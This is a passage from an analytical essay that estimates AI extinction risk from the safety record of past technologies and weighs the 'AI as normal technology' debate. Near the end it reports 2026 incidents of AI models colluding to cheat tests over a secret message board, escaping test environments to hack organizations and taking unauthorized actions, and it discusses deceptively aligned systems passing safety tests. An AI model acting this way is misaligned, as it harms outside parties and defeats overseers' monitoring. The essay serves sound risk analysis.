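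It would be odd, though, if the general risk from technology depended on which invention had prompted someone to ask. A historian of printing and a programmer worried about AI know the same history, so they should draw the same conclusion about whether railways were dangerous. This supports Thomas's view that the need for computers does not cancel the evidence from earlier technologies. But it is only an argument about how to reason. The study of natural extinction could also check its answer against other species, while nobody has records of other civilizations and their technologies.

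The bounds on natural extinction apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history. Most technologies on the list are too recent for that, so the bounds cannot fill this gap.

### Disasters that leave survivors

Observation selection matters much less for disasters that kill some people but not everyone. In the example from Ćirković and colleagues, raising humanity's chance of surviving the catastrophe from 10 to 50 percent lowers the factor from 5.5 to 1.5. At 99 percent, the factor is 1.005, too small to notice in any historical record. Wars and epidemics of the kind Steinhardt counted left many survivors who could record them.

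These smaller disasters also provide indirect evidence about extinction. If technologies had often come close to killing everyone, some of them would probably have killed a tenth or half of humanity, and historians would know. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* credits Michael Vassar with a version of this argument about nuclear war. Most nuclear wars would leave survivors, who would rebuild and have descendants. So if such wars were very likely, people today should expect to be living after at least one, but no full-scale war between nuclear powers has happened.

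This evidence is useful only for dangers that can also cause disasters short of extinction. A vacuum collapse would kill everyone, so we can't learn about its risk from the absence of smaller collapses. Railways could hardly have killed everyone without first causing many deaths that survivors could record. Even someone who refuses to treat humanity's survival as evidence can therefore learn about the risk from how few people railways killed.

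## Counting only inventions that could have looked dangerous

Both rules count the wheel and bronze as full trials, with the same weight as biotechnology, even though we know without any historical record that neither could have killed everyone.

In the drug example, suppose the doctors discover that 16 of the 24 patients took a sugar pill by mistake. Those 16 would have stayed healthy however dangerous the drug was, so only the other eight are evidence about it. With eight trials, the upper bound on the risk rises from 11.7 to 31 percent, and the chance of harming the next patient, by the rule of succession, rises from 3.8 to 10 percent. Similarly, if most general-purpose technologies had no way to kill everyone, most of the 24 in the record are not evidence about extinction risk.

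Someone who knows nothing about the next technology can count all 24, because the next one may well be harmless too. But if they already suspect that it could kill everyone, they should compare it with earlier inventions that could have raised the same suspicion, and there are fewer of those.

### Freitas-Groff's three counts

Freitas-Groff's 2023 study of reference classes for AI risk contains the published calculation closest to the one with 24 technologies. He calls the study a rough exercise. It won a second prize from among 135 entries in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, but the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

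He searched Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions for those that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared would cause extinction, and counted them in three ways. His tables give only the resulting chances, but working his formulas backwards gives the counts.

1. **By category.** He picked out every invention for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction. He then grouped these into fairly distinct categories, so that an invention that merely made an earlier one obsolete did not add to the total. This gives about 10 trials.
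2. **By invention.** He counted the threatening inventions individually, which gives about 91.
3. **From today's technologies.** He worked out what share of emerging technologies have plausible claims of extinction risk attached to them. He then used that share to estimate how many past technologies he would have found threatening. The answer is about 7.5, a fraction because it is an estimate and not a tally.

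Freitas-Groff estimated the chance that the next threatening invention causes extinction using the Jeffreys prior, which adds half an extinction and half a survival to the record. After n inventions without an extinction, the chance is 0.5/(n + 1), which he writes as 1/(2 + 2n). He also calculated an upper bound of 1 − 0.01^(1/n), the exact form of the rule of three at 99 percent confidence.

The first two columns of results below use his formulas, and the last two use the report's usual rules with the same counts. His own figures are for extinction within ten years of an invention.

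| What counts as a trial | Trials | Chance for the next (Jeffreys prior) | Upper bound at 99 percent confidence | Chance for the next (rule of succession) | Upper bound at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories of threatening invention | 10 | 4.5% | 37% | 8.3% | 26% |
| Threatening inventions, estimated from today's share | 7.5 | 5.9% | 46% | 11% | 33% |
| Individual threatening inventions | 91 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
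| The 24 general-purpose technologies | 24 | 2.0% | 17.5% | 3.8% | 11.7% |

The study labels the 99 percent bound a "99th percentile", which could mislead readers into thinking the risk is 99 percent likely to be below it. For ten trials without an extinction, that bound is about 37 percent, but under the Jeffreys prior the risk is 99 percent likely to be below about 28 percent.

Freitas-Groff also calculated the chance of extinction within fifty years of a threatening invention as 0.6 to 6.3 percent, with bounds from 5.5 to 49 percent. These figures are slightly higher than the ten-year ones because they rest on smaller counts of about 9, 81 and 6.9. Presumably he left out inventions less than fifty years old. The increase therefore reflects a shorter record and doesn't suggest that inventions grow more dangerous as they age.

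A fixed period settles when a technology's trial is over, which is hard to determine for the list of 24. But ten years is too short for some dangers. The Cuban missile crisis came 17 years after the first nuclear bombs, when nuclear weapons would have counted as a clean trial for seven years by the ten-year standard.

His weighted average of the three fifty-year chances is 3.9 percent, almost the same as the 3.8 percent from the rule of succession with 24 technologies. The agreement is a coincidence, so it does not independently confirm either figure. He used a less pessimistic prior, which lowers the result, and two of his three counts are much smaller than 24, which raises it.

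### What Freitas-Groff concluded

Freitas-Groff acknowledges that deciding which inventions would have seemed threatening is subjective, and that the estimates depend heavily on the prior, as they do for any record without extinctions. He expects the estimates to be too high. He suggests that the one from the Jeffreys prior might be treated as an upper bound, because it starts from a 50 percent risk and ignores other information, such as the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived.

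The 50 percent starting point is a good reason to think the figure is too high. Humanity's long survival is a weaker reason, since nearly all of it came before modern inventions. Someone with specific reasons to fear the next invention could also reasonably estimate a higher figure than his.

Inventions are only one of his reference classes, and he gave them far less weight than the arrival of intelligent species or the known threats to humanity. Across all the classes, his estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The weighted arithmetic mean is about 4 percent. The geometric mean, which very low estimates pull down much further, is about 0.03 percent.

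He concludes that historical cases are consistent with estimates of existential risk "in the single digits or low double digits". Existential risk includes extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. He finds some reason to doubt estimates of extinction risk in the middle or high double digits, because so many inventions that would have looked threatening did not kill everyone. Only one of his classes gives a figure that high. As many as 67 percent of the genera of large animals died out after humans spread around the world. He suspects that humans are a special case, since he knows of no other species that has caused many extinctions, but he concedes that they, as the most intelligent species, may be the best precedent for a more intelligent machine.

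How well the record of inventions supports these conclusions depends on which of his counts is right.

| Risk per threatening invention | Chance of no extinction in 7.5 trials | In 10 trials | In 91 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 60% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 45% | 35% | 1 in 15,000 |
| 20% | 19% | 11% | About 2 in a billion |
| 50% | 0.6% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

All three counts are strong evidence against a typical risk of 50 percent. With the two smaller counts, a risk of 10 percent fits the record well and 20 percent is still possible. With 91 trials, even 5 percent fits badly, so an estimate in the low double digits would need a reason to think the next invention is much more dangerous than the earlier ones.

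The smaller counts are more believable because many of the 91 inventions are presumably improved versions of one another, so their outcomes are correlated. If the musket had no way to kill everyone, the rifle probably had none either, and counting both exaggerates how much people have learned. Grouping inventions by category reduces this problem but adds another judgement about where to divide the categories.

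In an online discussion of the study, Freitas-Groff wrote that it had lowered his estimate of extinction risk from AI, but that his final estimate was still higher than the study's figures. One commenter worried that the figures would create a false sense of security about a technology unlike any before it.

### Relevance and sample size

People who forecast the cost of large construction projects face a similar choice. Flyvbjerg (2006) writes in *From Nobel Prize to project management* that a reference class has to be broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the project at hand. He found that railways cost 45 percent more than forecast on average, bridges and tunnels 34 percent more, and roads 20 percent more. A railway planner should therefore use the figure for railways, because it differs from the average for all transport projects and there are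 enough finished railways to measure it.

Narrowing the record of technologies cannot show that one sort of invention is more dangerous than another, because every subset of the record contains zero extinctions. It only reduces the number of trials, which makes both formulas give a higher risk. Anyone can therefore make an invention look more dangerous by describing it more specifically. At the extreme, no past invention is exactly like the next one, and with no trials the Jeffreys prior gives a 50 percent chance of extinction and no upper bound below 100 percent. Broadening the class, for example by adding pulleys and cotton gins, makes the risk look lower.

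Estimating from past cases is much easier when they include failures, as a story Flyvbjerg retells from Daniel Kahneman shows. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, whose members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then tried to recall similar teams. About 40 percent had given up, and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight. The expert needed only a handful of cases because they had gone wrong in different ways and to different degrees, whereas ten inventions that all had the same outcome are much less informative.

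Flyvbjerg also acknowledges that the method can miss unprecedented extreme outcomes and that choosing a class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies. Both limits apply to extinction caused by an invention.

Forecasters of construction costs can find out which reference class works best. *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 articles by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, describes a study that tried four classes on one building project, from construction projects in general down to the finishing of offices, and compared the forecasts with the project's final cost. After an extinction, nobody would be left to make the same comparison for a count of threatening inventions.

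Cantarelli and colleagues also report a criticism that the method is based on outcomes without regard to their causes. Freitas-Groff's approach partly avoids this problem, because leaving out bronze requires some idea of how an invention might kill people. But that idea comes from knowledge of bronze rather than the historical record. Someone who trusts such knowledge enough to exclude bronze could also use it to judge the next invention directly.

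The choice of count matters less to people whose prior is low. With Davidson's kind of prior and a 1 in 100 chance that the first threatening invention causes extinction, the chance for the next one is 0.9 percent after 10 inventions without extinction and 0.5 percent after 91. Under the Jeffreys prior, raising the count from 10 to 91 lowers the chance by a factor of more than eight.

Removing the harmless technologies weakens the evidence, and it should also raise the prior, because an invention that gives an informed observer reason to fear extinction deserves a higher starting estimate than one picked at random. A prior that seemed sensible for a list including the wheel and lean production may be too low for a list of weapons and engineered diseases.

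Freitas-Groff applied the same method to whether a major invention will transform the world on the scale of writing or the Industrial Revolution. Some inventions have done that, so the prior matters less. But the record still doesn't show which inventions to count, and that choice makes a large difference. The chance of transformation within ten years is 19.5 percent for inventions that seemed capable of it and 1.4 percent for historic inventions in general.

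### Judging past dangers in hindsight

In 2023, Freitas-Groff chose which inventions to count as threatening, already knowing that none of them had killed everyone. That knowledge could have made his count too high or too low.

Hindsight could make some inventions look safer than they did at the time. In a Palladium essay on failed predictions of apocalypse, Ben Landau-Taylor quotes Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, who said in a 1932 debate on disarmament that air power would wipe out European civilization in the next war. The airplane is one of the 24 technologies, but few people today would list it among inventions that might have ended the world. Anyone who leaves it out because the fear now seems exaggerated is excluding it because no catastrophe followed. Doing this repeatedly would make the record too short and the next invention look too dangerous.

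Hindsight can also make old inventions look more threatening than they could have looked at the time. People had to develop the idea of human extinction before they could fear it, and Moynihan (2020) traces that development in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*. A modern epidemiologist could easily describe how a disease from domesticated animals might kill everyone, but no early herder could have. Including such cases makes the record longer and more reassuring.

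A strict reader might count only inventions that people feared at the time. Landau-Taylor finds almost no popular fear of a technological apocalypse before the First World War, even while railways and electric light were changing daily life. When Benjamin Franklin watched early hot-air balloons, he foresaw that air power would transform war, but he hoped it would persuade rulers that war was foolish. The closest nineteenth-century equivalent to fear of a technological apocalypse was the "coal question", a worry among intellectuals that industrial civilization would collapse when the coal ran out.

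Most of the later fears concerned the end of civilization, which people could survive. Even in Olaf Stapledon's 1930 novel *Last and First Men*, a worldwide explosion leaves a few dozen people alive. If we count only inventions that experts seriously feared could cause extinction, the essay *On AI Doom* may be right that nuclear weapons are the only real precedent. With that single trial, Freitas-Groff's formulas give a 25 percent chance that the next such invention causes extinction, with an upper bound of 99 percent. Adding the airplane as a second trial lowers these figures to 17 and 90 percent.

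This standard is probably too strict, because people in 1800 might have missed dangers that a better-informed observer would have taken seriously. The count should instead depend on how an invention would look to a careful person who did not yet know the outcome. Freitas-Groff's third count comes closest to this standard, because he judged emerging technologies whose outcomes nobody knows. But he has to assume that threatening inventions were as common in the past as they are now. If technology has become more dangerous, fewer than 7.5 past inventions would have seemed threatening, and the chance for the next one would be above 5.9 percent.

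Fear of an invention can also lead people to take precautions that change the outcome. Landau-Taylor describes how dread of another industrial war led to the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warship construction. These efforts did not prevent the Second World War, but precautions against other feared inventions may have worked. The safety record of those inventions is therefore a poor guide to the risk from one that people fear but do little to control.

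Some dangerous inventions look safe at first. Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as safe chemicals for refrigerators, and scientists did not realize until the 1970s that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. A count of inventions that looked dangerous when new would leave out chlorofluorocarbons.

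## Carrying the figure over to AI

Applying a risk figure from past inventions to AI requires claiming both that past technologies had a low average risk and that AI's risk is close to that average. The record of 24 technologies is evidence only about the average, and counting different inventions would not change that. Two people can agree about the risk from steam engines and railways and still disagree about the risk from AI by a factor of 100, without either making an arithmetic mistake.

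### From the average to one technology

The upper bound of 11.7 percent provably also holds for technologies that differ in risk, as a bound on their average risk.

1. Let p1 to p24 be the risks from the 24 technologies, and let a be their average. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) and so on up to (1 − p24).
2. The average of these 24 survival chances is 1 − a.
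3. Replacing every number in a product with their average never makes the product smaller, as long as none of the numbers is negative. Mathematicians call this the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. The chance of a clean record is therefore at most (1 − a)^24.
4. If a is above 11.7 percent, (1 − a)^24 is below 5 percent, so the chance of a clean record must be below 5 percent too.

The proof fails if the outcomes depend on each other. Suppose one unknown fact, such as how fragile human societies are, has a 50 percent chance of making all 24 technologies fatal and otherwise makes them all harmless. Each technology then has a 50 percent risk, but the chance of a clean record is also 50 percent, not the 6 in 100 million it would be if the outcomes were independent. Less dependence between the outcomes would weaken the bound less.

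Even if outcomes are independent, a bound on the average risk does not limit the risk from the next technology. If the first 24 technologies carried no extinction risk and the twenty-fifth had a 90 percent chance of killing everyone, the first 24 would leave the same record we have now. The average risk across all 25 would be only 3.6 percent. An estimate of about 4 percent would be nearly right for the average but would greatly understate the risk from the twenty-fifth.

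The average risk is a good guide to a single technology only if we have no idea which technologies are dangerous. Suppose one of 25 technologies had a 90 percent risk of causing extinction, and was equally likely to be any of them. The probability of a clean record after the first 24 would be only 13.6 percent, because the dangerous one would probably have caused extinction already. A clean record would therefore be moderate evidence that no such technology exists. But if the reasons for suspecting a dangerous technology apply only to AI, the other 24 would have been harmless whether or not AI is dangerous, so their record is no evidence about AI. In the drug example, 24 healthy patients should reassure a twenty-fifth who resembles them, but not one with a known allergy to the drug.

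### The case for treating AI as ordinary

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor give two main reasons for putting AI in the same category as electricity. They expect AI to spread slowly and people to keep control of it as it spreads.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, and both from the longer process in which people and organizations change how they work. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden advance in AI models need not cause sudden changes elsewhere. One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed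 antibiotics, so it was partly predicting the illness from the treatment. Failures like this make hospitals, courts and insurers cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey that found 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

Slow adoption matters to extinction risk because it gives people time to notice harm and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 follow-up, that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when developers create it. Governments and companies therefore have many opportunities to intervene, however fast the models improve.

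They accept that AI will probably become more capable without limit, but distinguish capability from power. A system that could run a bank has little power if nobody gives it access to one. They describe many ways to control AI by withholding power: audits before release, monitoring during use, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a threshold, and the security principle of giving each program only the access it needs. They expect people to spend more of their jobs supervising AI. They also think companies have commercial reasons to be careful. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo had the strongest reputation for safety and did well, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence.

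Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to the fear that an AI system will pursue a goal in a way nobody intended. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. They reply that its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. They also doubt that AI will far surpass people who use AI tools. They predicted that it would not do meaningfully better than trained human teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

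If all of this is right, AI resembles electricity in ways that matter for safety. But slow adoption protects people only from dangers that grow with adoption. The journalist Derek Thompson presses this point in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agrees that much about AI looks normal, since earlier technologies also produced financial bubbles, displaced workers and went through a dangerous period before regulation. He is much less confident about what happens if AI begins to improve itself. He writes that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

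In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends on whether defenders can keep up. They point out that programs called fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until it breaks, have found security flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Although anyone could download them, they became mainly a tool for defence. Someone planning a biological attack also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can control access to these whether or not the attacker uses AI. Kapoor and Narayanan do not think this protection is automatic. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk and think governments have invested too little in protecting them.

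Their case also has limits that matter more for extinction than for economics. The original essay leaves out military AI, which they say needs separate analysis. It describes a world in which AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025, but says of what comes afterwards, "We do not know." The trial of AI as a technology will include that later period, just as the trial of electricity did not end with the first light bulbs. Finally, the guide explains that "normal" was never meant as a category that AI either fits or does not. The word is largely advice to treat AI as people treat other powerful technologies, which may be good advice but does not show that AI has the same chance of killing everyone as the technologies on the list.

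### The case against

The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, the research group that also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people at almost everything within a few years. The paper argues that the boldest users, not the most careful, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide disputes the significance of such figures. In a survey by the American Medical Association, many of the doctors who used AI used it for tasks like transcribing notes, and only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

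Who is right about doctors makes little difference to extinction risk. The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with use by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are expert users, face little regulation and can use a new model for their own research as soon as it works. A few powerful early adopters may be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if most of the economy takes decades to change.

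The group also rejects the idea that AI will level off near the best human performance. It compares this to concluding that nothing can go faster than 25 miles an hour because no runner has. Forecasting has improved several times since the 1980s, first because researchers identified unusually good forecasters and later because they found better ways to combine predictions. The group sees no reason to think the latest human record is the limit.

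This disagreement about ability explains much of the disagreement about control. The AI Futures Project agrees that audits and monitoring are valuable while AI is close to human level, mainly because they give people more time. It doubts they would work against a system much more capable than its supervisors. An ordinary company can protect itself from criminals with good passwords and software updates, but a spy agency also has to make sure its own staff are loyal, because no security system will stop a skilled enough insider. The group argues that, similarly, people will eventually need AI systems that do not want to harm them.

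An older literature discusses why an AI would pursue anything harmful. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the usual reasoning before criticizing it. A system that always acts to achieve some goal as fully as possible has a reason to control anything that could help, which may include most of the world's resources. It would then be in conflict with everyone else who needs them. But a system whose goal is easy to satisfy, or concerns only the near future, may have no use for more resources.

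Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Canadian legislators that many past warnings about technology were wrong, but that AI able to "automate the process of automation" is "different in kind" (transcript on openparliament.ca). Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives a 60 percent chance that AI will be able to improve itself in this way by 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor think obstacles outside the technology would remain even then, because a better design does not give a system access to laboratories, customers or legal permission. But in a footnote to their guide, they accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

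*AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, objects to an earlier step in the argument. It accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but argues that it does not follow that AI belongs with past technologies. The objection is logically correct, because a slow start does not distinguish technologies that could kill everyone from those that could not.

Being different is not enough to make AI dangerous, though, because every technology on the list was unlike anything before it. Writing was the first way to store knowledge outside a person's memory, and airplanes were the first machines to carry people quickly over any border. Ethan Zuckerman's review of the original essay, Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), describes AI as much less knowable than electricity or the internet, which is a reason for uncertainty more than for alarm.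 A difference should change an estimate of extinction risk only if it removes a reason why earlier technologies were survivable. People could stop using a steam engine, and it had no plans that depended on staying in use. An AI system with goals of its own and more ability than its operators might lack both of these safeguards.

### What AI agents did in 2026

Until recently, this argument relied almost entirely on predictions. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents involving AI agents, which carry out long tasks by taking actions on computers.

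In the spring, OpenAI tested a group of models on cybersecurity questions. The models instead began to cooperate on ways to cheat, and exchanged notes on a secret message board they had set up. Employees did not notice for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of that month, Anthropic announced that its own models had escaped from a test and hacked three organizations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). A week later, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, described a British safety evaluation in which agents built on both companies' models took unauthorized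 actions online.

These incidents count against the view that harm comes only from deployment. The hacked organizations were harmed by tests at companies they may have had nothing to do with, not by adopting a new product too quickly. The incidents also show agents pursuing a result by means their developers had not intended, which railways and printing presses have never done.

Other details fit the more optimistic view. OpenAI responded to the July hack by pausing some training for two weeks and introducing new security measures (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people would notice a robot stealing paperclips, stop it and change it. The prediction did less well in the spring, when nobody noticed for weeks that the models were cheating on a test. That delay did not matter much, but a similar one could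 matter a great deal with a more capable system that had a more harmful aim.

None of the incidents came close to killing anyone. Cheating on a test also suggests a goal limited to the test, and AI Impacts says that goals of this kind need not lead to a struggle over resources. The incidents are therefore much better evidence that agents can act against their developers' wishes than that agents have lasting goals of their own.

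Someone unsure whether AI belongs with the 24 technologies can average over the two possibilities. Suppose they are 80 percent sure that it does, and would put the chance of extinction at 3.8 percent if it does and 30 percent if it does not. Their overall estimate is 0.8 × 3.8 + 0.2 × 30, or about 9 percent. Two-thirds of that comes from the possibility they consider less likely. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why being fairly confident that AI belongs with the 24 technologies does not justify using the 3.8 percent figure.

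### Whether AI has a reference class at all

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this whole calculation, including the 3.8 percent. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argues that past events cannot provide the odds of extinction from AI because such an extinction would be "an event like no other".

Narayanan and Kapoor compare extinction from AI with events that are easier to forecast. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the answer by about 20 percent. Political events are harder to forecast. When forecasters considered whether Greece would leave the eurozone in 2015, they could have treated it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Extinction from AI resembles past events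 even less. Narayanan and Kapoor consider animal extinctions, accidents that killed many people, and past transformations such as the Industrial Revolution, and conclude that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A risk without precedents can still be estimated if there is a good theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones. They also know how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, so they can extend the pattern to larger impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

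They were writing mainly against high estimates of AI risk, which they thought governments might use to justify restrictions. But the argument works equally well against low estimates. If the Industrial Revolution is no guide to the odds of losing control of AI, then neither are steam, railways and the factory system. A reader who accepts the argument cannot use the 11.7 percent bound or the 3.8 percent chance as figures for AI, or cite the clean record to dismiss someone else's estimate of 20 percent.

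It is consistent to reject past technologies as a source of odds for extinction while relying on them to predict slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI is similar enough to earlier technologies for familiar patterns to apply, unless there is specific evidence to the contrary. Because past technologies spread at different speeds, people can study what made some of them slow. They can't study extinction this way, since no technology has caused it and there is nothing to compare with the harmless cases.

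The AI Futures Project accepts that AI risk is hard to quantify but objects to treating an uncertain risk as zero. It cites the economist Tyler Cowen's description of two schools of thought about the coronavirus in early March 2020. "Base-raters" noted that very bad outcomes are rare and that the world seldom changes quickly. "Growthers" saw that cases were rising exponentially and correctly expected the growth to continue. The AI Futures Project admits that this is one favourable example, and that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, proved unfounded.

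The base-raters erred by giving too little weight to specific evidence about the virus. A base rate can still be useful to someone who is ready to abandon it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree". If so, the 24 technologies are a poor class for AI but perhaps not a worthless one. It is reasonable to start with the figure from a poor class and ask how much evidence would change it.

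### How strong the evidence about AI must be

A 1 in 26 chance of extinction equals odds of 1 to 25, or one case of extinction for every 25 of survival. New evidence multiplies these odds by its odds factor. To reach a chance of q, the factor must be 25 × q/(1 − q). For 20 percent, that is 25 × 0.2/0.8, or 6.25.

The factor is the probability of seeing the evidence if AI will cause extinction, divided by the probability of seeing it if AI will not. The last two columns of the table give an invented example of evidence with each factor.

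| Chance of extinction from AI | Odds | Factor needed, starting from 1/26 | How often the evidence appears if AI will cause extinction | How often it appears if AI will not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 1/400 | 0.2% | 80% |
| 0.4% | 1 to 249 | About 1/10 | 9% | 90% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | About 1/4 | 20% | 80% |
| 3.8% | 1 to 25 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2.8 | 84% | 30% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 6.25 | 75% | 12% |
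| 50% | 1 to 1 | 25 | 75% | 3% |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 475 | 95% | 0.2% |

Moving from 4 percent to 10 percent requires only evidence that is nearly three times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one where AI is survivable, and people often change their minds on weaker evidence. Reaching 95 percent requires evidence that would almost never appear in a world where AI is survivable. Someone who holds that view needs either very strong evidence specific to AI or a good reason not to start from 1 in 26.

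The weight of a piece of evidence depends equally on how likely it would be if AI were going to kill everyone and how likely it would be otherwise, but people who find the evidence alarming often consider only the first. Escapes from tests are to be expected in the fatal case, but some early accidents would probably also happen if engineers eventually made AI safe. If incidents like those of 2026 had a 90 percent chance of happening in the fatal case and a 60 percent chance otherwise, their factor would be 1.5, and the chance of extinction would rise from 3.8 to 5.7 percent. If they had only a 30 percent chance otherwise, the factor would be 3 and the result 10.7 percent. Someone might even argue for a factor below 1, because early public failures lead companies to take precautions they would otherwise have skipped.

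Multiplying the factors for several pieces of evidence is valid only if each piece adds something new. Two unrelated findings with a factor of 2.5 each would have a combined factor of 6.25, enough to raise the chance to 20 percent. If the second finding repeated the first, the chance would stay at 9 percent, its level after one finding. The incidents of 2026 involved similar models from two companies over a few months, so counting each one as new evidence would overstate their combined weight.

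The result also depends on the starting probability, and 1 in 26 comes from a prior that many people would reject as too pessimistic. A factor of 25 raises 1 in 26 to 50 percent, but it raises the 1 in 1,024 from the earlier example to 2.4 percent. It would be a mistake to choose the higher starting point because AI seems dangerous and then count the same danger again as evidence. It would also be a mistake to multiply the 11.7 percent bound by an odds factor, because the bound is not a probability that AI will cause extinction.

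### Evidence that could supply the factor

In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of its developers or users, is a similar case. They argue that the true risk may be zero and that research could help show whether it is. The AI Futures Project doubts that this makes AI special, because an unknown fact could be just as decisive for the risk of nuclear war. Both sides can agree that new evidence could change the present figure for AI, and their arguments may help researchers decide where to look for it.

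According to the theory that AI Impacts describes, the fatal case is more likely if AI systems pursue open-ended goals than if they finish a task and stop. Agents repeatedly acquiring money, computing power or access beyond what their tasks required would be evidence for a factor above 1, especially if they did so in many unrelated settings. If agents instead kept to limited access over years of difficult work, despite real opportunities to take more, that would be evidence for a factor below 1.

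Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not clearly outperform trained teams with good tools at forecasting, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions are useful here because they could prove wrong. If AI systems became clearly better than those teams at such persuasion, supervisors would be less able to trust their own judgement about what a system told them. If AI stayed near the teams' level, one route to losing control would look less likely. Success at self-improvement would count towards a higher risk even on Narayanan and Kapoor's view. How much higher would depend on whether the obstacles they describe, such as regulation and the need for experiments in the physical world, still slowed the improved systems down.

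Control of AI depends on how quickly people discover unauthorized behaviour and whether they can stop it. If detection times fell from weeks to minutes even as agents became more capable, that would support the idea that people can manage AI as they manage other machines. Longer delays, or systems that kept doing damage after their developers tried to shut them down, would be evidence against it. A low number of reported incidents would be weak evidence by itself, because agents could be behaving well or people could be failing to catch them.

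Safety tests have the same weakness. Researchers call a system deceptively aligned if it behaves well only while people are watching, and such a system might pass a test as easily as a safe one. Suppose AI would always pass some test if it were not going to cause extinction, and would pass 95 percent of the time if it were. Passing would then have a factor of 0.95 and would lower the chance of extinction only from 3.8 to 3.7 percent. If the 95 percent were instead 10 percent, passing would lower the chance to 0.4 percent.

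Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. They think the advantage lies with developers, who can examine the inside of a system as well as its behaviour and can use other AI systems to help. The AI Futures Project expects that advantage to disappear once a system is much more capable than the people examining it. Researchers can test part of this disagreement by building deceptive systems and measuring how many of them other researchers catch. The results would be most informative about systems no more capable than the ones tested.

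## Comparing the figures with AI risk estimates and accepted levels of risk

Published estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone run from nearly zero to 99.99 percent. The two figures from the record of technologies, a 12 percent upper bound and a 4 percent chance, fall in the lower part of that range, but most of the published estimates are answers to a different question.

The 4 percent is a risk per technology, so it covers AI's whole trial, whether that lasts ten years or three hundred. Many forecasters instead give a risk by 2100, and a few give a risk within a decade. Converting one to another requires an assumption about how the danger changes over time. A 10 percent risk within ten years grows to 54 percent by 2100 if the danger continues at the same yearly rate, but it stays at 10 percent if the danger ends after those ten years.

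The outcomes also differ. AI researchers often ask each other for their "p(doom)", or probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of control. A person's p(doom) in the broader sense should be higher than their estimate of extinction.

### Estimates from individual researchers

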